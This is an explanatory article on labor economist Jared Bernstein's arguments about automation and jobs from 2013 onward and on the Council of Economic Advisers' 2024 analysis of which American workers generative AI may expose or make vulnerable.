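# Jared Bernstein on generative AI and work as chair of the Council of Economic Advisers

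## His case against blaming robots for lost jobs, 2013 to 2019

Jared Bernstein is an American labor economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) from June 2023 to January 2025, when generative AI became a question of economic policy. Bernstein (2023), in *Written Testimony of Jared Bernstein*, told the Senate that he started out in music, spent some years as a social worker in New York City, and then earned a doctorate at Columbia University in a program that applied economics to social welfare. In 1992 he joined the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, where he and the labor economist Lawrence Mishel wrote *The State of Working America*, a survey of jobs and pay. He co-authored nine editions of it. In 2009 he joined Vice President Joe Biden's staff and became his chief economist. By 2014 he was a senior fellow at another think tank, the Center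 on Budget and Policy Priorities, and in 2021 he returned to government as a member of the CEA.

Congress established the Council of Economic Advisers in 1946 to advise the president on economic policy. According to the White House, the Council has three members, including a chair whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and prepares the annual *Economic Report of the President*.

Bernstein's writing about machines and work repeatedly uses a few terms. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. A technology substitutes for workers when it does their tasks, and complements them when it makes their own work more productive. Full employment is a labor market in which nearly everyone who wants a job can find one, and it is the goal by which Bernstein judges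 the rest. In *Getting Back to Full Employment* (2013), Bernstein and Dean Baker, an economist and a founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, argued that workers in the bottom half of the wage scale win real raises only when unemployment is low enough to give them bargaining power. On this view, anyone who blamed robots for scarce jobs was excusing economic policy.

### The 2014 essay and its arithmetic

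Bernstein (2014) made his best-known statement of the case in *Before blaming the robots, let's get the policy right*, a *New York Times* essay responding to *The Second Machine Age*, in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT described digital machines taking over more and more human work. He used a thought experiment that he credited to the economist Alan Blinder. Thomas Jefferson's chief economist sees a report from 2013 showing 1.5 percent of the workforce in agriculture, against 90 percent in his own day, and warns the president of mass unemployment. He would have been wrong, because most of the millions of people whom farm machinery displaced found work elsewhere.

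In the 2014 essay, though, Bernstein had to explain a gap between productivity and employment that he had helped to make famous. In 2011 he had published a chart in which the two rose together for decades and then separated, with productivity speeding up as job growth slowed. He wrote at the time that this suggested "the possibility of a structural change". Martin Ford, a writer who expected machines to make most workers redundant, reproduced the passage in *Productivity and Employment* (2011) to support his own forecast.

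The explanation starts from a definition. If Y is output and L is hours worked, then

Y = (Y/L) × L

because the hours cancel. Y/L is productivity. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the change in each logarithm from one year to the next is roughly a growth rate, which gives

job growth = output growth − productivity growth

Here Bernstein uses hours as a stand-in for jobs. If output grows by a fixed amount each year, faster productivity growth means fewer jobs. But output growth has rarely been fixed. More efficient production lowers prices, so people buy more, and that extra demand had kept employment growing alongside productivity for decades.

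He took the formula and growth rates from Mishel, who set them out in the Economic Policy Institute's *Don't Blame the Robots for Slow Job Growth In 2000s*. The last row below is Bernstein's counterfactual, in which output keeps growing at its 1990s pace while productivity grows at its actual 2000s pace.

| Annual growth | Output | Productivity | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2000 | 3.3% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
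| 2000–2007 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 2000–2007, had output kept pace | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Bernstein estimated that job growth of 1.2 percent instead of 0.3 percent would have meant seven million more full-time jobs. In the table, job growth fell by 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. Slower output growth accounts for 0.9 points of that drop. Faster productivity growth, where any effect of robots would appear, accounts for the other 0.3, or a quarter.

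But an identity holds whatever the causes are. The counterfactual row assumes that output could have grown by 3.3 percent with the same technology, and the algebra doesn't rule out that technology helped hold output down. Machines might replace workers, who might then spend less, reducing demand. Bernstein raised this possibility and gave two replies. Business investment in equipment and software had slowed in the 2000s, which is odd if firms were rushing to automate. And if new technologies bring both fewer jobs and less growth for a whole business cycle, he asked, "why undertake them?"

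The investment point is good, since Mishel put the growth of business capital in the 2000s at about half its pace in the previous two decades. The rhetorical question is weaker, because a firm buys a machine to cut its own costs and has no reason to consider the effect on national demand. Bernstein's case is stronger because he had better evidence for other causes: large trade deficits, a housing bubble that burst, and austere budgets afterwards. Mishel added that productivity had grown even faster in the late 1990s, at 2.4 percent a year, while total hours grew by 1.9 percent. Rapid productivity growth plainly could coexist with a jobs boom when demand was strong.

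Bernstein did not claim to have settled the matter. He wrote that predictions of mass unemployment had been wrong for centuries, but that this did not make them wrong now. He also wrote that none of his evidence was "dispositive" against Brynjolfsson and McAfee, whose examples could conceivably add up to more technological unemployment in future. He concluded that the first step was to eliminate the unemployment caused by bad policy, and the next was to assess the effect of robots. As chair in 2024, he still called mass displacement the wrong starting assumption.

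### The productivity argument

Four months later, Bernstein made a shorter version of the case, which he kept using, in a June 2014 blog post titled *Where's the Automation in the Productivity Accounts?* He noted that output per hour had risen by 1 percent over the past year and by an average of 0.8 percent a year since 2011, and that the trend had slowed since the early 2000s. If machines were displacing workers faster than before, firms would be producing more with fewer hours, and productivity growth should have accelerated. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, reprinted the core of the post in *Morning Must-Read* (2014). In that passage Bernstein called weak demand and weak investment the simpler explanation, wrote that "the problem isn't productivity; it's negligent policy," and demanded that believers in the robot story account for the mismatch.

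Bernstein accepted that machines displace workers all the time. But he argued that they were not doing so faster than before, so they could not explain why jobs had become scarcer.

Factory work was the hardest case for his argument, because the usual figures showed output rising while employment collapsed. In July 2018 he discussed a paper by the economist Susan Houseman. The Upjohn Institute's *Susan Houseman's new working paper is lauded by Jared Bernstein* (2018) quotes his account of it. Computers and electronics made up only 13 percent of manufacturing output but supplied most of its measured growth. Without them, real growth in manufacturing was less than half the private-sector average from 1979 to 2000, and 12 percent of that average in the 2000s. Houseman concluded that trade had contributed significantly to the loss of factory jobs and found little evidence that automation had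 caused it.

During the Democratic presidential primary in October 2019, Andrew Yang, a technology entrepreneur, was campaigning on the claim that self-driving trucks would soon put 3.5 million truckers out of work, along with many of the 7 million people who worked at the truck stops, motels and diners that served them. Elizabeth Warren had said that trade caused more job losses than automation, and an Associated Press fact-checker had disputed her claim. Bernstein and Baker (2019), writing in the *Washington Post*, sided with Warren. Productivity had grown at just over 1 percent a year since 2005, compared with almost 3 percent from 1995 to 2005, and other advanced economies had slowed too. Unemployment was at a 50-year low. Real pay at the 10th percentile of the wage scale had risen by 2.8 percent a year for four years, helped by state and city minimum wages. That would be hard to explain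 if machines were making low-paid workers redundant.

Their rival explanation was the "China shock", the surge of imports from low-wage countries in the 2000s. The number of factory jobs stayed at around 17 million from 1970 to 2000, even as factories automated. Between 2000 and 2007, before the Great Recession, 3.4 million of those jobs disappeared, while the trade deficit widened by 2.4 percent of GDP.

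This is a strong account of the years up to 2019, but it has a gap as a reply to Yang. He was talking about trucks that did not yet drive themselves, and slow productivity growth in the past is poor evidence about a technology that firms have not yet adopted. Baker had conceded a similar point in the CEPR's *The Robots Taking the Jobs Industry* (2019), where he noted that official forecasters had missed both the 1995 upturn in productivity and the 2006 slowdown. In their joint article, Bernstein and Baker wrote that "the problem isn't and never was automation," with none of the caution Bernstein had shown in 2014.

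### Wages and the skills explanation

Bernstein and Mishel first applied the test of acceleration to wages in the 1990s, before the argument about robots. Most economists then explained rising inequality by skill-biased technical change, the theory that new technology, such as computers, raises demand for college graduates faster than colleges can supply them, and so widens the gap between graduates' pay and everyone else's.

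Mishel and Bernstein replied in *Technology and the Wage Structure* (1998) that technology had favored skilled workers for many decades, including decades when inequality was not rising. It could explain the rise in inequality in the 1980s only if its effect had grown stronger. They measured technology by spending on equipment, computers and research, and checked whether industries with more technology shifted toward graduates faster in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1970s. They found no significant acceleration, but technology's effect on the lowest-paid women was more adverse in the 1990s than in the 1970s, which fit the conventional theory.

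Bernstein and Mishel (2001), in *Seven Reasons for Skepticism about the Technology Story of US Wage Inequality*, added evidence from pay. Computers kept spreading in the 1990s, but the wage advantage of male college graduates over men with only a high-school education, which had grown by 1.5 points a year in the 1980s, grew by just 0.3 points a year from 1989 to 1997. Starting pay for new graduates, presumably the workers best matched to the new machines, fell by 7 percent over the same years. The theory also did not explain the large part of the growth in inequality that was between workers with the same schooling and experience. Some of the apparent reward for skill had other causes. The federal minimum wage, for example, lost 30 percent of its real value in the 1980s, which pulled down pay at the bottom and widened the measured gap.

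Both men were open about their policy motive. If technology causes inequality, education is more or less the only cure. In *A Bit More on Technology, Jobs, and Wages* (2014), a blog post that followed the *Times* essay, Bernstein complained that this diagnosis moved attention "from institutional power imbalances to individual shortcomings". He wanted higher minimum wages, stronger unions and full employment as well as better schools.

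Bernstein never fully rejected the theory. In The American Prospect, he called it "a good telescope and a lousy microscope" because it helped explain how the economy absorbed ever more graduates over many decades but was useless for explaining wage trends in any particular decade. In the same essay, he used the economist David Autor's division of work into routine, manual and abstract tasks. He expected robots to keep taking routine production jobs. He thought manual work that needs adaptability was safe for now (robots install windshields on an assembly line, but people replace broken ones), and that abstract work, meaning high-level reasoning, statistical analysis and nuanced communication, would continue to complement the machines. These predictions depended on what computers could do in the mid-2010s. A decade later, the CEA under Bernstein suggested that AI may be skill-biased.

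### Losses that a national average can hide

A blogger who writes as Sandwichman agreed with Bernstein that policy was to blame for lost jobs, but objected to the productivity argument because it relies on one number for the whole economy. He argued in *Nineteen Ninety-Six* that productivity is a ratio of two huge aggregates whose contents keep changing, so comparing it across periods can mislead.

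A hypothetical example shows how machines can displace many workers while overall productivity grows slowly. Suppose 50 factory workers each produce $100 of goods an hour and 50 service workers each produce $40, for an average of $70. New machines then let 40 factory workers make what 50 used to, and the other ten find jobs in services. Factory productivity rises by 25 percent, but the overall average rises only from $70 to $74. That is under 6 percent, or little more than half a percent a year if the change takes a decade, even though one factory worker in five has lost a job. Because nobody in the example ends up unemployed, it is consistent with Bernstein's view that machines were not causing mass joblessness, for which the low unemployment of 2019 was better evidence than slow productivity growth. But it weakens the inference that slow productivity growth means little displacement.

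In 2017, Acemoglu and Restrepo published evidence in *Robots and Jobs* that the losses from robots were concentrated in certain areas. They compared American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, by how heavily their industries had adopted industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers, they estimated, lowers the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent, an effect they found to be distinct from that of Chinese imports. Brown, in *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, reports that the version they later published put the loss from each robot at about six jobs in its own area and 3.3 nationally, once the model allowed for benefits such as cheaper goods elsewhere. The national total was about 400,000 jobs, and Detroit was the most exposed zone.

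Mishel and Josh Bivens, his colleague at the Economic Policy Institute, replied within months in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*. They accepted the local estimates as high-quality work but rejected the step from local to national losses, which needed a model that assumed full employment at both ends of the period and left no room for weak demand. Even if the model was right, they said, the losses were small. The highest national estimate in the 2017 paper, 670,000 jobs over 17 years, works out at about 40,000 a year, and by their calculation trade with China had four times the annual effect between 1999 and 2007. The 2017 paper had also found that other investment in information technology was neutral or positive for employment.

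Later research has mostly favored the optimists, at least in studies of individual firms. *American workers need lots and lots of robots*, a 2022 review by the economics blogger Noah Smith, lists studies from Canada, Spain and Japan in which companies that adopted robots later employed more people. But a firm with robots can grow by taking business from rivals without them, so these results don't show that robots increase employment overall. According to Brown, Acemoglu and co-authors found this pattern in France, where the adopters became more productive and profitable while employment across their industries fell.

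Acemoglu and Restrepo's own numbers support Bernstein's ranking of trade above robots, but the evidence from Detroit contradicts his flat statement in 2019 that automation was never the problem. Mishel and Bivens also acknowledged that robots could weaken demand and raise unemployment by shifting income from workers to owners, who save more of it. Bernstein had found this causal path hard to see in the data in his 2014 essay. Mishel and Bivens thought the government could offset the effect with looser monetary policy or more public spending.

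### If productivity speeds up

Bernstein's productivity argument depended on a slowdown that may have ended. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reported that Brynjolfsson, whose book Bernstein was answering in 2014, put US productivity growth at roughly 2.7 percent for 2025, nearly double the average of the previous ten years, and credited AI. Growth was slower in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the annualized rate for that quarter alone, the sort of noisy quarterly number that Bernstein used to warn against. Still, 2.1 percent is about twice the pace that he and Baker cited against Yang.

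Faster productivity growth removes Bernstein's reason for dismissing the claim that robots are taking jobs, but it does not prove that claim. Productivity also grew quickly in the late 1990s, when the country had the full employment and rising low-end wages that he held up as the model. He and Baker wrote in 2019 that they would welcome a speed-up because it would make higher living standards easier to pay for. Under the identity from the *Times* essay, though, each extra point of productivity growth requires an extra point of output growth to keep hours from falling. The identity does not determine whether demand will grow enough to produce it.

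## What he said about AI as chair, and the executive order of October 2023

On 11 July 2023, a few weeks after the Senate confirmed him as chair, Bernstein spoke about generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content from patterns in its training data) at a summit on work held by the news outlet Semafor. He said "nobody knows" how AI will affect productivity, "even the most renowned experts," according to Semafor's *Biden's economic adviser says people only care if AI displaces white-collar workers* (2023). He compared AI to earlier technologies and said economists would watch whether it substituted for existing jobs or complemented them. He could "see areas of both". He could not yet use productivity figures, his main evidence in the 2010s, to judge AI's effect, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only eight months earlier.

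The double standard over job losses annoyed him. When blue-collar workers lose their jobs, he said, a lot of people seem to think "that's just life", but when white-collar jobs are at risk the reaction is "wait, hold on a second". He made a similar complaint about trade in *Remarks by CEA Chair Jared Bernstein at the Council on Foreign Relations* (2024), where he described the old advice that people in hollowed-out towns can just move as an "insult". His complaint about the double standard is a little hard to reconcile with his 2019 line that automation was never the problem, though he did not specify at the summit whether machines or imports had displaced the blue-collar workers he had in mind.

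### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI that covers security, civil rights, privacy and work. Under one of its eight guiding principles, all workers "need a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining," and AI should not "undermine rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue worker surveillance" or cause harmful disruption to the labor force.

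Section 6 set tasks to carry out the principle, and the main ones were due within 180 days, by 27 April 2024. One task required Bernstein, as chairman of the CEA, to send the president a report on how AI affects the labor market. The order gave no further guidance on the report's contents. On 21 March, the Council released *The 2024 Economic Report of the President* (White House, 2024), which included a chapter on AI. In July it released *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), which acknowledged "vast uncertainty" about how the technology would develop and who would adopt it.

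The order required the Labor Department to report on how well federal agencies could support workers who lost their jobs to AI or other new technology. The report had to assess existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and federally funded job training, and identify options for further help, including new legislation. The department also had to consult unions and workers and write principles for employers covering the risk of displacement, pay and safety, and the data that employers collect about their staff. Separately, it had to make clear that employers who use AI to monitor or assist workers must still pay them for all the hours they work.

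None of this was very forceful. Other agencies only had to "consider" encouraging employers to adopt the principles, and the labor section created no new benefits for people who lost their jobs.

Bernstein is not known to have commented publicly on the order itself. He came closest in a June 2024 speech to a union, when he praised the Labor Department's principles without naming the order that had required them.

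The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it in his first days in office, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes. In his replacement order of 23 January 2025, he told agencies to suspend or revise what they had done under the old one, according to Brightmine's *Trump's Executive Orders*, a guide for employers. The new order's policy statement, which CustomsMobile reproduces, does not mention workers. The stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security.

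### The CNN interview, March 2024

Bernstein said more about AI in March 2024, when the Council had just estimated that about 10 percent of American workers were in occupations potentially vulnerable to AI, meaning those with high exposure to AI and relatively undemanding tasks. CNN got the findings first, and Egan reported them, along with an interview, in *10% of US workers are in jobs most exposed to artificial intelligence*.

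Bernstein explained the Council's work by comparing it to public health, where he said the question would be who was most likely to catch a virus and "what can we do to vaccinate them?" This is gloomier than the Council's own analysis, because nobody gains from catching a virus, whereas the Council thought that AI might make some of the most exposed workers more productive. The comparison also implies policies aimed at particular people ahead of a particular threat, whereas the full employment and higher minimum wage he had pressed for in the 2010s help low-paid workers whatever the threat to them is.

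He did not say what the vaccine would be. He told CNN that the administration wanted policies that would lower the risk of AI displacing workers, and that it was talking to unions about being ready for AI, especially in services but also in manufacturing. He said governments had "underattended to" social media as it evolved, and added, "We won't let that happen with AI." The new administration revoked the October 2023 executive order ten months after he made these remarks.

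On jobs, he said the wrong place to start was to "assume without question it will massively displace workers". He explained, "That's not the history of technology in the workplace." He was objecting to making that assumption "without question", and he left open the possibility that evidence might eventually support the same conclusion. This position is closer to his caution in 2014 than to his certainty in 2019.

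Bernstein was much firmer on inequality. He said there is always some new technology, but "society has the level of inequality that policymakers are willing to accept". He was applying to AI his old reply to the skills explanation of wage gaps. The Council had warned in the same week that AI could widen income gaps if it replaced lower-paid workers and complemented higher-paid ones. The two statements are compatible, because policy can offset a technology's effect on pay. But Bernstein went further and promised that "we're not going to let technological developments determine inequality". A White House cannot keep that promise alone, since only Congress can raise the federal minimum wage or change the tax code.

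### The speech to the Communications Workers, June 2024

The members of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) include call-center staff and a growing number of video-game workers. Bernstein spent most of his speech to the union's political conference on wages, pensions and organizing victories. He recalled that when he and Biden first sat down to talk, in December 2008, Biden pulled from his pocket a chart by Bernstein and Mishel that showed middle-class incomes falling behind economic growth.

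He then turned to AI, for which he said the administration had to "look around corners". In the prepared text, which the White House published, he wanted to use AI to grow the economy while protecting workers from its risks and giving them a voice in how employers adopt it. If AI raised productivity, "as some economists believe it will," workers should get their fair share of the gains, a goal he said the union's own committee on AI shared. This is the worry behind the chart in Biden's pocket, that growth from AI could fail to reach middle-class pay, as earlier growth had.

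The means he cited were the Labor Department's principles, which encourage firms and workers to develop uses of AI together, and rules for the government's own use of AI. He also said the administration was consulting unions that had already negotiated protections against harmful uses of AI, naming the Writers' Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Bernstein had long seen bargaining as the way workers get a share of economic gains.

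He left AI out of other speeches where it would have been relevant. On 30 April 2024 he spoke to the Economic Club of New York (2024) about the market failures that justify government action. He discussed unemployment, climate change, trade and housing, then took questions on inflation and the national debt, without mentioning AI. Three weeks later, in *Remarks by CEA Chair Jared Bernstein at the Anti-Monopoly Summit* (2024), he spoke about monopsony, the power of employers to set wages when workers have few alternatives. He cited one estimate that the average manufacturing worker earns about 65 percent of what their work adds to the firm's revenue, and a Treasury review that put the typical wage loss from monopsony at 15 to 25 percent. He didn't apply this to AI, but it gives a reason for the concern he raised with the CWA, because an employer with that much power can keep most of what a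 new technology adds.

In October 2024 Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates of job losses from robots Mishel had disputed, shared the Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson. Bernstein congratulated them in *Statement by CEA Chair Jared Bernstein* (2024) and said their work had informed the Council's analysis of inequality and bargaining power. He again said nothing about AI, but he named *Power and Progress*, in which Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology benefits most people only when workers have enough power to claim a share.

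### How much history can prove

Bernstein's appeal to history in the CNN interview has good support. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured how fast the mix of American jobs has changed since 1880. They sorted occupations into 20 groups, took the change in each group's share of total employment over a decade, ignored the sign, and added up the results:

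churn = Σ |share at end − share at start|

Sales jobs, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points. Business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, adding 1.4.

By this measure, 1990 to 2017 was the calmest stretch in nearly 150 years, even though personal computers and the internet spread through workplaces during it. The most turbulent was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 points and transportation's roughly halved as the railroads declined. Automation also caused alarm in those decades, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a commission on it, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the automation to come. A larger share of the population has a job today than in 1964.

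Churn is a poor test for technological unemployment, though. Shares of employment always add up to 100 percent, so if every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs, churn would be zero. The employment rate is better evidence, but it rose partly because women entered the workforce, while men's participation declined and automation hit less-educated men hardest. The economy kept creating jobs, but that does not show that the people who lost the old ones did well.

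Deming and his co-authors were wary of assuming the calm would last. They thought AI could be a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy and keeps improving, as steam power and electricity did. They also found signs that change had already sped up. Retail sales employment fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023 while the economy added more than 19 million jobs, and churn rose sharply after the pandemic, although they could not tell whether COVID-19 or technology was responsible.

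The harder objection is that the jobs displaced workers move into can be automated too. In the past, machines took over some tasks, and people moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, many of them new. In research cited by Deming and colleagues, Autor and others linked patents to new job titles since 1940. They found that between 1940 and 1980 inventions tended to automate factory production but to augment clerical work, and office employment grew. But since 1990 secretarial and back-office jobs such as billing have fallen by more than half as a share of employment.

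That took decades, and by then people had other work to move to. If AI can learn a new task about as soon as the task appears, there may be no other work to move to. The economy would still generate new work, but people would not necessarily do it. No earlier technology could learn new tasks this quickly, so the historical record contains no test of this possibility.

The Council's partial reply, which Egan quotes, was that most jobs are bundles of tasks and AI can automate only some of them. Airlines still employ pilots more than a century after the first autopilots, and a self-driving school bus may still need an adult on board to look after the children. This argument works only as long as the bundle includes something only a person can do, which the objection disputes. Deming and his co-authors add that people want more education and health care as they grow richer, so productivity gains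 there are unlikely to cut employment much, but this assumes that people will still provide those services.

A better reply is that AI may spread slowly. In 1899, twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and by the early 1920s factories had electrified just half their capacity. If AI spreads at a similar pace, workers and governments will have time to adjust. But Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, repeats his forecast. The staff's own estimate, that nearly 100 million jobs are at risk over ten years, deserves less weight because they got it by asking ChatGPT to assess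 job descriptions.

The losses visible so far are smaller and have fallen on young workers. Semafor reported in July 2026 that a Stanford analysis had found early-career jobs in AI-exposed fields down 4.8 percent in a year. That is a bad year for graduates but far from mass displacement. Bernstein was right that nobody should assume mass displacement without question, but the history he relied on cannot rule it out.

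The argument from history does not lead to any particular policy either. In September 2025 a Trump White House adviser also dismissed fears of mass job loss, according to Axios' *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers* (2025). The adviser concluded that expecting government to step in underestimates the "adaptability and resourcefulness of the private sector". Bernstein shared much of the optimism about jobs, but he thought workers would get their share of the gains only if government and unions made sure of it.

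### The Economic Policy Institute's position

The Economic Policy Institute, where Bernstein used to work, saw less need for any AI policy. It argued that AI probably won't directly threaten American workers' pay or jobs, and that the real danger is the imbalance of power between workers and employers. The argument depends on whether employers have real power over wages. If they do, unions, minimum wages and unemployment policy can change pay a great deal, and technology by itself is roughly neutral. In a competitive labor market, supply and demand set wages, so a large change in pay must reflect something like technology.

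The institute's best example is hiring software. In the mid-2010s, many employers used programs that automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for more than six months, and reformers proposed a ban. The institute replied that a ban would only have changed who got hired, since there were too few jobs for everyone who wanted one. More economic demand would have created jobs, and long-term unemployment did fall quickly once overall unemployment came down.

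Bernstein would have agreed with nearly all of this, and his line about the inequality that policymakers accept is close to the report's argument. He and the institute differed on whether AI needed its own policies. The institute supported contract clauses on AI where unions could win them, but it expected very little from labor policy aimed specifically at AI and worried that it would distract from strengthening workers' bargaining power. Bernstein wanted to find the workers most at risk and protect them in advance, and he endorsed federal guidance on how employers should use AI.

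The institute also predicted that most AI-specific policies would never be adopted, because politicians would move on to the next fad. The labor provisions of the 2023 order were adopted, and the next president undid them. Their reversal still supports the institute's preference for laws and union contracts, which a new president cannot cancel by executive order.

The institute's case is weakest in treating power and technology as separate causes. It accepts that employers can use technology to gain leverage over their staff, but it says the root of the problem is the existing imbalance of power. Yet workers have leverage largely because their employer needs them. If AI can do the work of call-center agents, a strike by those agents is less of a threat, so the technology has weakened their bargaining power without any change in labor law. The institute allowed that AI might be the exception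 to its history. "It's possible," it wrote, but it said there was no evidence of this yet.

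## The Council's 2024 estimates of which workers AI threatens

The Council's two documents on AI and work make up one analysis. The White House's March 2024 chapter, *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the reasoning and first results. Its July companion report explains the method in full and adds results by age and union membership. The Council issued both while Bernstein was chair, but they aren't statements of his own views, and parts of them are somewhat inconsistent with his earlier writing.

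### Prediction, productivity and wages

The Council treated AI as a technology for prediction, in a very broad sense. An AI system uses data to estimate something, such as the next word of a sentence or whether a piece of fruit is ripe, and a person or machine then acts on the estimate. The Council counted any technology that lets a firm use more capital and less labor as automation, including a windmill that grinds wheat. Older automation worked best on tasks that varied little, such as stamping identical metal parts. Fruit picking is harder to automate because each piece ripens at its own pace, but a machine that can predict ripeness and how to detach the fruit can do it. On this view, AI extends automation to work that used to be too variable for machines.

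The Council was cautious about productivity. It cited large gains in particular workplaces but wrote that "a productivity boom is not guaranteed," and it saw no gains from AI in the national figures. Factories got the most from electricity only after their owners had rebuilt them around it. Firms also spend heavily at first on things that statisticians don't count as investment, such as new business practices and employees' knowledge, so measured productivity can be low while a technology is spreading. If the statistics lag, slow growth in the early years is poor evidence that machines aren't displacing workers, which is a problem for the productivity argument Bernstein had relied on in the 2010s.

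On wages, the Council drew partly on skill-biased technical change, a theory Bernstein had criticized for years. By one estimate it cited, the growing pay advantage of college graduates accounts for 75 percent of the rise in earnings inequality from 1980 to 2000. But it noted that this advantage had been flat for two decades, especially among men. It preferred to consider tasks as well as schooling, because typists and paralegals had similar educations, but computers eliminated much of the typists' work while demand for paralegals grew. Still, it concluded from its own results that AI "may be a skill-biased technology".

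The chapter also cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence of local losses from robots, which doesn't fit Bernstein's flat statement about automation in 2019.

### How the measure works

To work out which workers AI might affect, the Council started with O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes what people do in each occupation. O*NET rates the importance of 41 work activities to each job on a scale of 1 to 5. The Council used the Pew Research Center's list of 16 activities that Pew had judged highly exposed to AI. They include processing information, thinking creatively and working with computers, but also operating vehicles and controlling machines.

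Some activities are important in nearly every job, so the Council standardized the ratings. For each activity it subtracted the average rating across the workforce and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. A standardized rating of 1 means that the activity is one standard deviation more important in this occupation than in the average job. Then:

AI exposure = average standardized importance of the 16 exposed activities − average standardized importance of the other 25

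A score of zero means that the two sets of activities matter equally. The Council called an occupation highly exposed if its score was above the 75th percentile of occupations, or about 0.25. Twenty percent of workers are in highly exposed occupations.

High exposure could be good or bad for a worker, depending on whether AI complements or replaces them. To separate the two cases, the Council used a second O*NET scale, which rates how difficult or complex each activity is in a given job. For the activity of checking compliance with standards, reviewing forms for completeness rates 1, evaluating a complicated insurance claim rates 4, and ruling on a complicated motion in court rates 6. The Council standardized these ratings too and averaged them over the 16 exposed activities to get each occupation's AI-related performance requirements. It reasoned that firms can automate simple work cheaply,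 but may profit more in difficult work by giving workers AI as a tool. It labeled highly exposed occupations with requirements below the workforce median "potentially AI-vulnerable". These occupations employ about 10 percent of workers.

Architecture and engineering is the most exposed of the major occupational groups, with a score of 0.44, and 90 percent of its workers are in highly exposed occupations. But its performance requirements are 0.81 standard deviations above average, so only 4 percent of its workers are potentially AI-vulnerable. Office and administrative support is the opposite case. Along with transportation, it is where vulnerable workers are most concentrated, because the exposed tasks are central to the job and mostly simple. Individual occupations show the contrast best:

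| Occupation | AI exposure | AI-related performance requirements | Council's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineers | 0.75 | 1.35 | Exposed, high requirements |
| Billing and posting clerks | 0.71 | −0.98 | Potentially AI-vulnerable |
| Judicial law clerks | 0.80 | −0.58 | Potentially AI-vulnerable |
| Writers and authors | −0.50 | −1.11 | Not highly exposed |

The first two rows make sense, but the last is hard to believe. The Council ranked writers among the 25 least exposed occupations, alongside bartenders and dancers, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and it mentioned in the same report that screenwriters had just bargained for protection against AI. The list of activities is probably part of the reason, because it counts interpreting information for others and giving advice as unexposed, though chatbots were already doing both. The Council did warn that exact rankings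 were sensitive to small choices of definition.

The other weak point is the assumption that work people find difficult is also difficult for AI. Performance requirements correlate at 0.61 with an older measure of abstract work, the kind that computers had complemented since the 1980s. The Council was in effect assuming that AI would complement abstract work too, as Bernstein, in the mid-2010s, had expected computers to do.

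### Who the Council thought was vulnerable

Exposure was highest in the lower middle of the pay scale. The Council sorted occupations into ten groups by average earnings and found that more than a third of workers in the third and fourth groups from the bottom were highly exposed. CNN had put the figure for the third group at nearly 40 percent, which fits the Council's wording, but the Council shows the share only in a chart and gives no exact number in its text. More than a quarter of workers in the top two groups were also exposed, though their jobs mostly had high performance requirements. The Council based its warning about wider income gaps on this pattern.

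The differences by education are the largest:

| Full-time, year-round workers | High AI exposure | Potentially AI-vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 10% |
| Men | 19% | 9% |
| Women | 20% | 12% |
| No high-school diploma | 11% | 9% |
| High-school graduates | 17% | 14% |
| Some college | 22% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 21% | 6% |

Workers with a bachelor's degree were more exposed to AI than those who had stopped at high school, but less than half as likely to be vulnerable. This difference in vulnerability is the main evidence for calling AI skill-biased, and it comes almost entirely from the difficulty ratings.

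The exposed share varied little between regions, from 18.5 to 20.5 percent, but it varied more between neighborhoods and counties. The most exposed places included parts of Silicon Valley and Washington, while the places with the most vulnerable workers were often small cities or rural areas. Only one area, in Manatee County, Florida, was in the top 25 for both exposure and vulnerability, so the places where AI spreads fastest may not be the ones that need help.

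Bernstein expects bargaining to spread the gains from AI, but the union figures are discouraging. About 10 percent of wage and salary workers belong to a union, compared with only 9 percent of highly exposed workers, and vulnerable workers are no more likely than others to be members. The Council concluded that many of the workers at risk had no union, and that firms might need other incentives to consider the harm to their staff.

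### What the estimates could not show

The Council found some signs that the occupations it considered vulnerable were already in trouble. Employment in them had grown more slowly than in other exposed occupations for nearly two decades, and the gap widened in the late 2010s. Compared with 2015–2019, people in vulnerable jobs were slightly more likely to change occupation in 2022–2023, mostly moving to work that wasn't highly exposed, and slightly fewer people were moving into vulnerable jobs. The vulnerable occupations had also barely become more complex since 2007, while work in general had become considerably more demanding.

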